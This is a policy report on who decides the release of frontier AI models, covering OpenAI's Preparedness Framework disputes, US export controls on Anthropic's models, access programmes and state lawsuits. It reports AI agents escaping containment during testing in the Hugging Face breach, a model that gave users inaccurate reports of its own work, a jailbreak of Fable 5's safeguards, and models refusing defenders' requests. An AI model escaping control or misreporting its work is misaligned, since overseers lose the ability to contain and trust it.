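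According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the tests in India when an employee mentioned them to one director in a corridor, after a long board meeting at which nobody had raised the subject. Hagey also reports that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She had voted to dismiss him, so she is not a neutral source, but Microsoft's admission supports the account of the tests in India.

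OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating calls for several protections, including measures to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them when they use it heavily inside the company. Safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those measures, and the dispute was about what the framework required.

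OpenAI replied that the framework required safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) returned to this dispute after the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had that autonomy.

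The breach also raised the question of whether those models had already reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. Johnson thought a plain reading of the framework suggested they had, but he saw room for argument. One of the framework's two tests for Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The other requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later designated Astra as its first Critical model, which confirmed that it had not given that rating to the models behind the breach.

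### Delays at Meta and Google

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar …* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg did not say when Muse was originally due to launch, what the company's tests had found or who had asked for more time. He used the delay to argue that each lab can set its own safe pace, three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. His account may well be true, but he is its only source and it supports his argument.

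In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Google did not release it that month. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* relays a Bloomberg report that the model wrote poor code. Google reportedly added more programming examples to its training data in late June, found that they helped less than it had hoped, and restarted training. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners.

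In August, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a report by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and could bring Gemini 4 forward to fill the gap. Google released Gemini 4 models that autumn. The reported reason for the delay was commercial, and no safety body had to intervene. It is simpler for staff to argue that a model will lose to its rivals than that it might cause harm, because the people they must persuade already want to win.

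| Decision | Who advised | Who is known to have decided | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update | Expert testers, some of them uneasy | Nobody by name | Who weighed the testers' doubts against the user trial |
| Release GPT-6 Astra after a delay | Staff who tested the model and its safeguards | Nobody by name | What the SAG recommended |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers with safety concerns | Nobody by name | Whether any leader wanted to release it |
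| Test GPT-4 in India | Not the joint safety board | Microsoft, as a company | Whether anyone at OpenAI agreed beforehand |
| Release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Unknown | Nobody by name | Whether the SAG endorsed OpenAI's reading of the rule |
| Delay Muse | Unknown | Nobody by name; Zuckerberg announced it | What the tests found |
| Shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro | Unknown | Nobody by name | Whether Google formally cancelled it |

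### How the decisions go wrong

The GPT-4o update failed because nobody had measured the harm it caused. An outsider can look for similar gaps before a launch by comparing a company's rules for model behaviour with its published test results. If a company forbids a behaviour but reports no test for it, good overall scores are weak evidence that the model avoids it. Inside a lab, the warning sign is that people who have used the model report problems the scores don't show. OpenAI had such reports about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 but relied on the scores.

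People can also assume they have approval without getting it. In India, the people running the test went ahead without asking the body that was supposed to approve it. Directors could discover this by asking for a dated record of the approval, as Toner did in Hagey's account. Outsiders rarely see such records, but they can notice when a company talks about when it will launch a model before publishing any case for the model's safety, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. OpenAI may have been right to expect the safeguards to work, but an adviser who then concluded that they would not had a harder time making that case.

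When a company reads its rules narrowly, this usually shows in its replies to critics. It points to a qualifying phrase, as OpenAI did with "in conjunction with", or declines to explain how a rule applies. A narrow reading can be correct. If OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only to autonomous models, its critics had misread the framework. But a reading offered only after the release is suspicious, because nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that the rule was so limited. Companies could remove most of the doubt by publishing their interpretation with the test results.

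Deadline pressure is harder to demonstrate, since a hurried review and a quick, competent one can take the same number of days. The clearest account is of the original GPT-4o's release in May 2024. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test the model and that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether it was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. A fixed public date that arrives before the tests are complete is a sign of deadline pressure, but it doesn't prove that the date determined the outcome. Companies sometimes change or miss such dates, as OpenAI did when it gave up its October plan for GPT-6.1 Astra and Google did when it missed its June deadline.

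### Whether safety staff can stop a release

Showing that safety staff can stop a release against the wishes of a lab's leaders would require a case in which the leaders wanted to release a model, the staff objected and the lab did not release it. None of these cases clearly qualifies. Testers doubted the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of concerns about its cyber abilities, but then released it. The researchers who worried about GPT-6.1 Astra got the result they presumably wanted, but their leaders were publicly asking for caution at the time and may have needed little persuading.

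The cases support the weaker claim that safety findings can stop a release when the people in charge accept them. Before September 2026 even that was open to doubt, because there was little public evidence that OpenAI had abandoned a finished frontier model over its behaviour.

However, public cases are a biased sample. Meta's delay became widely known only because Zuckerberg found it useful to mention. Suppose 20 models reach a safety review in a year. Staff quietly block five, the company announces it is withholding one, and it releases the other 14. An outsider would see one refusal in 15 decisions, or about 7%, when the true rate is six in 20, or 30%. Even more would be hidden if teams held back models they expected to be refused.

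If leaders dismiss a tester's doubts and nothing bad happens, nobody publishes an account of that either. The public knows about the doubts over the GPT-4o update because the update failed within days and OpenAI explained why. Testers may have raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, and outsiders would not know. The hidden cases could therefore mean that safety staff have more or less influence than they appear to, and counting more public announcements would not settle which.

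OpenAI's grounds for withholding a model have visibly changed. In the spring of 2025, the company used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and they did not block a launch. By September 2026, it was holding back its newest model partly because the model gave users inaccurate reports of its own work. Unlike the testers of the GPT-4o update, an employee who raises that problem today can point to a written promise and a precedent.

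## When a government takes part in the decision

A lab's leaders usually decide when to release a model, but US officials intervened twice in June 2026. They used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released, and they asked OpenAI to offer a new model only to customers the government had approved. Both companies complied. No federal law required a lab to get permission before releasing a model.

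### The order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on AI on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

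Under Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the framework should let a developer find out whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer would work with officials to choose these partners, which get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days may therefore come well before a public launch.

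The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a lab could lawfully refuse to take part. But a lab could not easily tell whether the framework covered its model. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and Coleman (2026) describes the benchmarks as classified in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

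The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing frontier models. The Biden administration began this testing. CAISI continues it under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models before the order. CAISI can tell other officials what a model can do, but it has no power of its own to stop a release.

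### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

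Lutnick sent the letter after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a hostile country's military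 intelligence service.

The law firm considers the letter unprecedented in several ways. The department had previously applied its rules only to a model's weights, if at all, and had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person.

Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the letter, but it could have challenged it in court. Instead, it complied, called the matter a misunderstanding and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada did sue, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

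Few officials needed to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. The NSA was testing Mythos and lost access along with everyone else, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*. This suggests that nobody had planned for the letter's effects within the government.

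On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought the safeguards that had led to the controls were strong, and it is hard to tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet.

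### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved.

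OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, though it acknowledged there might be unforeseen risks. It also objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree. The June order was voluntary, the framework did not exist yet, and there are no reports of an export control letter to the company. But it had just seen Anthropic lose two models. Anthropic's loss was probably not OpenAI's only reason for cooperating, because Axios' source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before the letter to Anthropic.

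OpenAI announced on Tuesday 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 more widely that Thursday, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. It is unclear who cleared the release. Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' source. He had also written publicly that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports. But the White House said on 7 July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

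The White House's wording fits the June order, which rules out preclearance. The wording also means no official has to answer for the release if it goes badly. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) describes a 9 July TechCrunch article about how little was known of the government's evaluations of Sol and Fable.

### How a voluntary arrangement can bind

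A lab that receives a government request has to consider what officials might do if it refuses. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

Suppose that cooperating delays a launch by *d* days, and that a forced withdrawal would hurt the lab as much as *L* days of delay. If cooperating lowers the chance of a withdrawal from *p* to *q*, it is worthwhile when

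*d* < (*p* − *q*)*L*

OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. A day of withdrawal probably harms a lab more than a day of delay, because customers have already built their work around the model. If it is three times as harmful, which is only a guess, *L* is 57, and cooperating is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of withdrawal by 13/57, or about 23 percentage points. A government may therefore need to force very few withdrawals before other labs find it hard to refuse its requests.

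Cooperation doesn't reduce *q* to zero. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick still sent his letter three days after the release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also relays a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, officials went from asking to ordering within days.

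The settlement with Anthropic attached a penalty to breaking some voluntary promises. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

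Anthropic also promised to provide staff and computing power for the government's tests. That should make the tests better, but the officials who evaluate Anthropic's models will depend partly on Anthropic's help.

### A standard that nobody could read

The most common complaint about the June interventions was that no lab could have known what it had to do to avoid them. Government and industry had not agreed how serious a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had to be before officials should act. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no lab could release anything, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

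After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. The company that had just lost its product wrote this scale, so one would expect the scale to favour leaving Fable 5 on sale. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already presented.

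Anthropic and the officials may have judged Fable 5 by different standards. Anthropic asked how much danger the model added to what was already available. Officials may have asked whether anyone could get past the safeguards of a model whose maker had advertised its underlying abilities as exceptional. Either standard is defensible, but a lab needs to know beforehand which one applies.

The framework that the White House completed in August could have settled this, but officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials discussed it on 4 August with a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to it. The text was still unpublished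 on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling". A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because they can design their safeguards around the tests while smaller labs have to guess.

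Coleman reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion spares many small developers from rules they cannot read, but it weakens the case for the framework as a security measure, because nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 within hours.

There is a good case for government review even if officials misjudged Fable 5. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If criminals misused such a model, much of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and others with no say in its release. Officials also have classified intelligence that labs lack about who might attack and how. The Hugging Face breach in July strengthened the case, because OpenAI had misjudged how well it could contain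 its own models.

Some secrecy may be justified too. Publishing detailed benchmarks could show an attacker which abilities the government fears most, or help a developer train a model to pass the tests. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. Anthropic takes roughly this position, supporting a government power to block unsafe releases if Congress creates it by law and the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

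### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

In early June, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in a blueprint for a federal law. Labs would have to submit frontier models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts this with a proposal that Anthropic published eight days later, which is modelled on aviation safety and would let the government stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

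Khan points out that the effectiveness of OpenAI's rule would depend on CAISI's capacity. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and labs would release models without a completed evaluation. CAISI's operating budget in July 2026 was $15 million, about 18% of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated it needed to carry out Trump's AI plans.

Even with more money, CAISI would have trouble measuring some of the risks in the blueprint, because there is no agreed test for loss of control or for AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the labs. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term.

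A government test could influence a release even if the government had no power to block it. A chief executive who went ahead after a bad result would have to explain that choice to the board, to customers and perhaps to a court. OpenAI's blueprint keeps labs liable for severe harm and gives them no blanket protection from lawsuits, so the result could be used as evidence against the lab. But the test would have this influence only if people outside CAISI and the lab learned the result, and if the law defined the liability more precisely than the blueprint does.

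OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. It calls this "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that states had developed first. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, repeated the case in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Khan worries most about the timing, because Congress could cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them.

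### Purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, a government can also pressure a lab. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Contract talks broke down, and in March 2026 the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

Any customer may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The supply-chain label goes further because it shows other buyers that the government considers the company a security risk, so a lab can lose more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the federal courts in late June, when *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the department was looking for other AI suppliers.

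Some dealings between Anthropic and the government continued despite the dispute. Federal agencies were among those that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, and Bove described relations on 1 July as an uneasy truce. There is no public sign that the company gave up its limits on military use to get Fable 5 back. The two disputes involved different departments and legal powers, but a company negotiating with one department is unlikely to ignore its dispute with another.

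### European powers and an American accord

The European Commission has clearer legal powers than the US government. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

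The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission's power mostly begins once a model is on the market. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted a frontier model or fined its provider under these rules so far.

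In the United States, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Unlike the review of GPT-5.6, the accord gives officials no part in individual releases. Its main effect may be to put promises on record. A company that breaks a public promise about safety can face a claim that it misled people, and California has made such a claim against OpenAI.

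### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The case began with the Hugging Face breach. Bonta had set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

No court has yet tested the state's allegations. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It alleges that in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

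OpenAI has acknowledged that it tested models without their usual safeguards and relied on isolation to contain them. The dispute is mainly about whether these choices were reasonable given what OpenAI's staff knew. The complaint's introduction attributes the choices to "OpenAI" as a whole, much as the company's own statements do. If the case goes ahead, internal documents and sworn testimony could reveal who approved the tests and whether anyone objected.

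The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

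The lawsuit relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be

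80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people the company misled, and reach a much larger sum. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could give a judge lasting influence over decisions that research leaders now make.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs have had similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard. Those incidents are a weaker defense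 against the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because that claim depends on the company's own promises.

Suing after the event means the government doesn't have to evaluate every model in advance. But a lab may learn what the law required only when it loses a case, so suing does little to solve the problem of an unknown standard.

### China's approval rules

China uses approval before launch much more routinely. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities publish a standard with numerical pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse.

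A Chinese developer therefore knows more about the test than Anthropic did in June. But the test mostly checks for forbidden content, including political content, and does little to measure whether a model could break into a computer network. The rules also do not apply to models a company uses only internally, so they would not have covered an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

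The table compares the governments' powers and how they have used them so far.

| Government | Delay | Restrict | Withdraw | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By request; did so with GPT-5.6 | By requiring export licences; did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Indirectly; Anthropic disabled both models to comply with the licence rule | Penalties for breaking export controls, none reported against a lab; the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
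| European Union | No approval needed before launch | Yes; no known case | Yes; no known case | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; no known case |
| California | Only through a court; no order yet | Only through a court; has asked for changes to OpenAI's practices | Only through a court; no order yet | Penalties and loss of profits; has asked for both from OpenAI |
| China | Yes, through routine assessment and registration | Yes, through rules on particular services | Can order a service to stop; no known case against a frontier model | Yes; no known case against a frontier lab |

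## Deciding who gets access and on what terms

A lab that releases a model also has to choose who may use it, which of its abilities they get, and what they must pay or agree to. These choices can differ between users of the same underlying model, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The table lists the options from narrowest to widest. Company leadership usually has formal authority over all of them, so the second column names the people whose judgement probably matters most in practice.

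| Who can use the model | Who chooses | In its favour | What it costs | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | Research and safety leaders | Staff can find faults before strangers use the model | No sales, and little outside scrutiny | Yes, within hours |
| Named partners | Senior leaders, sometimes after talks with officials | Organisations with the most to protect can prepare | Everyone else waits, including the partners' competitors | Yes, but partners keep what they learned |
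| Vetted professions | Staff who judge applications | Specialists get abilities that are too risky for the public | Slow checks, and some honest applicants fail them | Yes, one account at a time |
| Paying customers | Product and sales leaders, who set prices and terms | Revenue, and a record of who is using the model | Those who cannot pay go without, and misuse is harder to watch | Yes, but customers have built work around it |
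| Everyone | Product leaders | The widest benefit and the most feedback | Free use takes computing power, and more people try to misuse the model | Yes, with a public outcry |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Chief executive | Users do not depend on the lab | Users can remove the safeguards | No |

Price also helps determine who uses a model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $12 on Astra and $3 on Sol, so a firm with thousands of such jobs may never use the stronger model even though it is allowed to.

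### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to offer to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) described this as a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

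Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

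Anthropic chose Glasswing's members because they are responsible for software that many others rely on. This is sensible because a flaw repaired in Linux also protects hospitals and power companies outside Glasswing. The criterion does less to protect software that a hospital or power company has written for itself. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and only one is a bank. Security firms that compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks did not have access to a tool that those two could use.

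Four of the eleven (Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) bought shares in Anthropic's private sale seven months later. They would belong on almost any list of companies with critical software, so the overlap is not evidence of favouritism. But Anthropic was choosing among companies it also depended on for chips, computing or money, and nobody outside Anthropic checked the choice.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new partner had to meet security requirements, presumably because anyone who broke into a partner's account could also use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

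That is the company's own count. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. The head start is therefore most useful if partners can finish repairs before attackers get a comparable model. The public got Fable 5, with its stronger safeguards, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement.

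### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI chose a wider form of staged access for its models' cyber abilities. Any security team can apply to its Daybreak programme, and OpenAI decides how much each approved team may do. The company introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it argued that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers used AI at scale.

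Many defenders had also been complaining that frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A request for code that exploits a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone testing their own system. A model that responds based only on the request has to refuse both or help both, whereas Daybreak also takes account of who is asking.

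| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Ordinary users | Approved adults, companies and governments | Approved companies; a few individuals as exceptions |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems; research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
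| GPT-6 Astra | Usual refusals | Usual refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI then considers who they are, the risks, the intended use and their ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can meet the last criterion more easily than a newcomer. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval, and members may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

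An organisation's administrator must turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and it must also be enabled for each request. The rules for GPT-6 Cyber are stricter. OpenAI must verify the organisation's security arrangements, and requests made through the company's programming interface must come from an approved network address.

These rules probably keep out many people who would do harm, but they also limit some independent researchers, who find and report a lot of software flaws. A researcher who works alone can get Blue, which reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra. The restrictions also tightened with the newer model. A Blue user inside a Red-approved company gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra but needs Red itself for GPT-6.2 Astra.

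Vetting cannot rule out a dishonest employee at an approved company. OpenAI can close that person's account, but they would still have any working method of attack they had already obtained.

### Models that only the lab can use

A lab's own staff usually get a model before any partner or customer does, as OpenAI's did with Astra. Internal deployment deserves its own decision because the risks differ. Staff are less likely than outside users to ask for help with a crime, but they may give a model access to source code, training systems and other models, where a mistake or deliberate sabotage by the model could spread.

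A lab has good reasons to let its staff use a model first. They can find faults while few people depend on it and use it to look for weaknesses in the lab's security. The lab also gains an advantage that competitors cannot see. If Anthropic released a model 100 days after training it, the company's 14-day wait would still leave its researchers 86 days to use the model to help develop the next one before anyone outside had access.

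A pause in public releases can lengthen this period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed internal launches as well as commercial ones. Outsiders cannot directly compare the two delays.

People outside the labs mostly have to rely on what labs choose or are obliged to disclose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some agents that only staff will use, if those agents substantially extend what AI can do, but its promise to publish reasons applies to major releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports can reveal more about unreleased models because they have to justify training a model as well as releasing it.

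California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to explain in its public framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

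SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they make the model available to others. A lab could therefore use a very capable model internally for months without having to disclose anything about it under SB 53. The reporting requirement also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which, according to IT之家, excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

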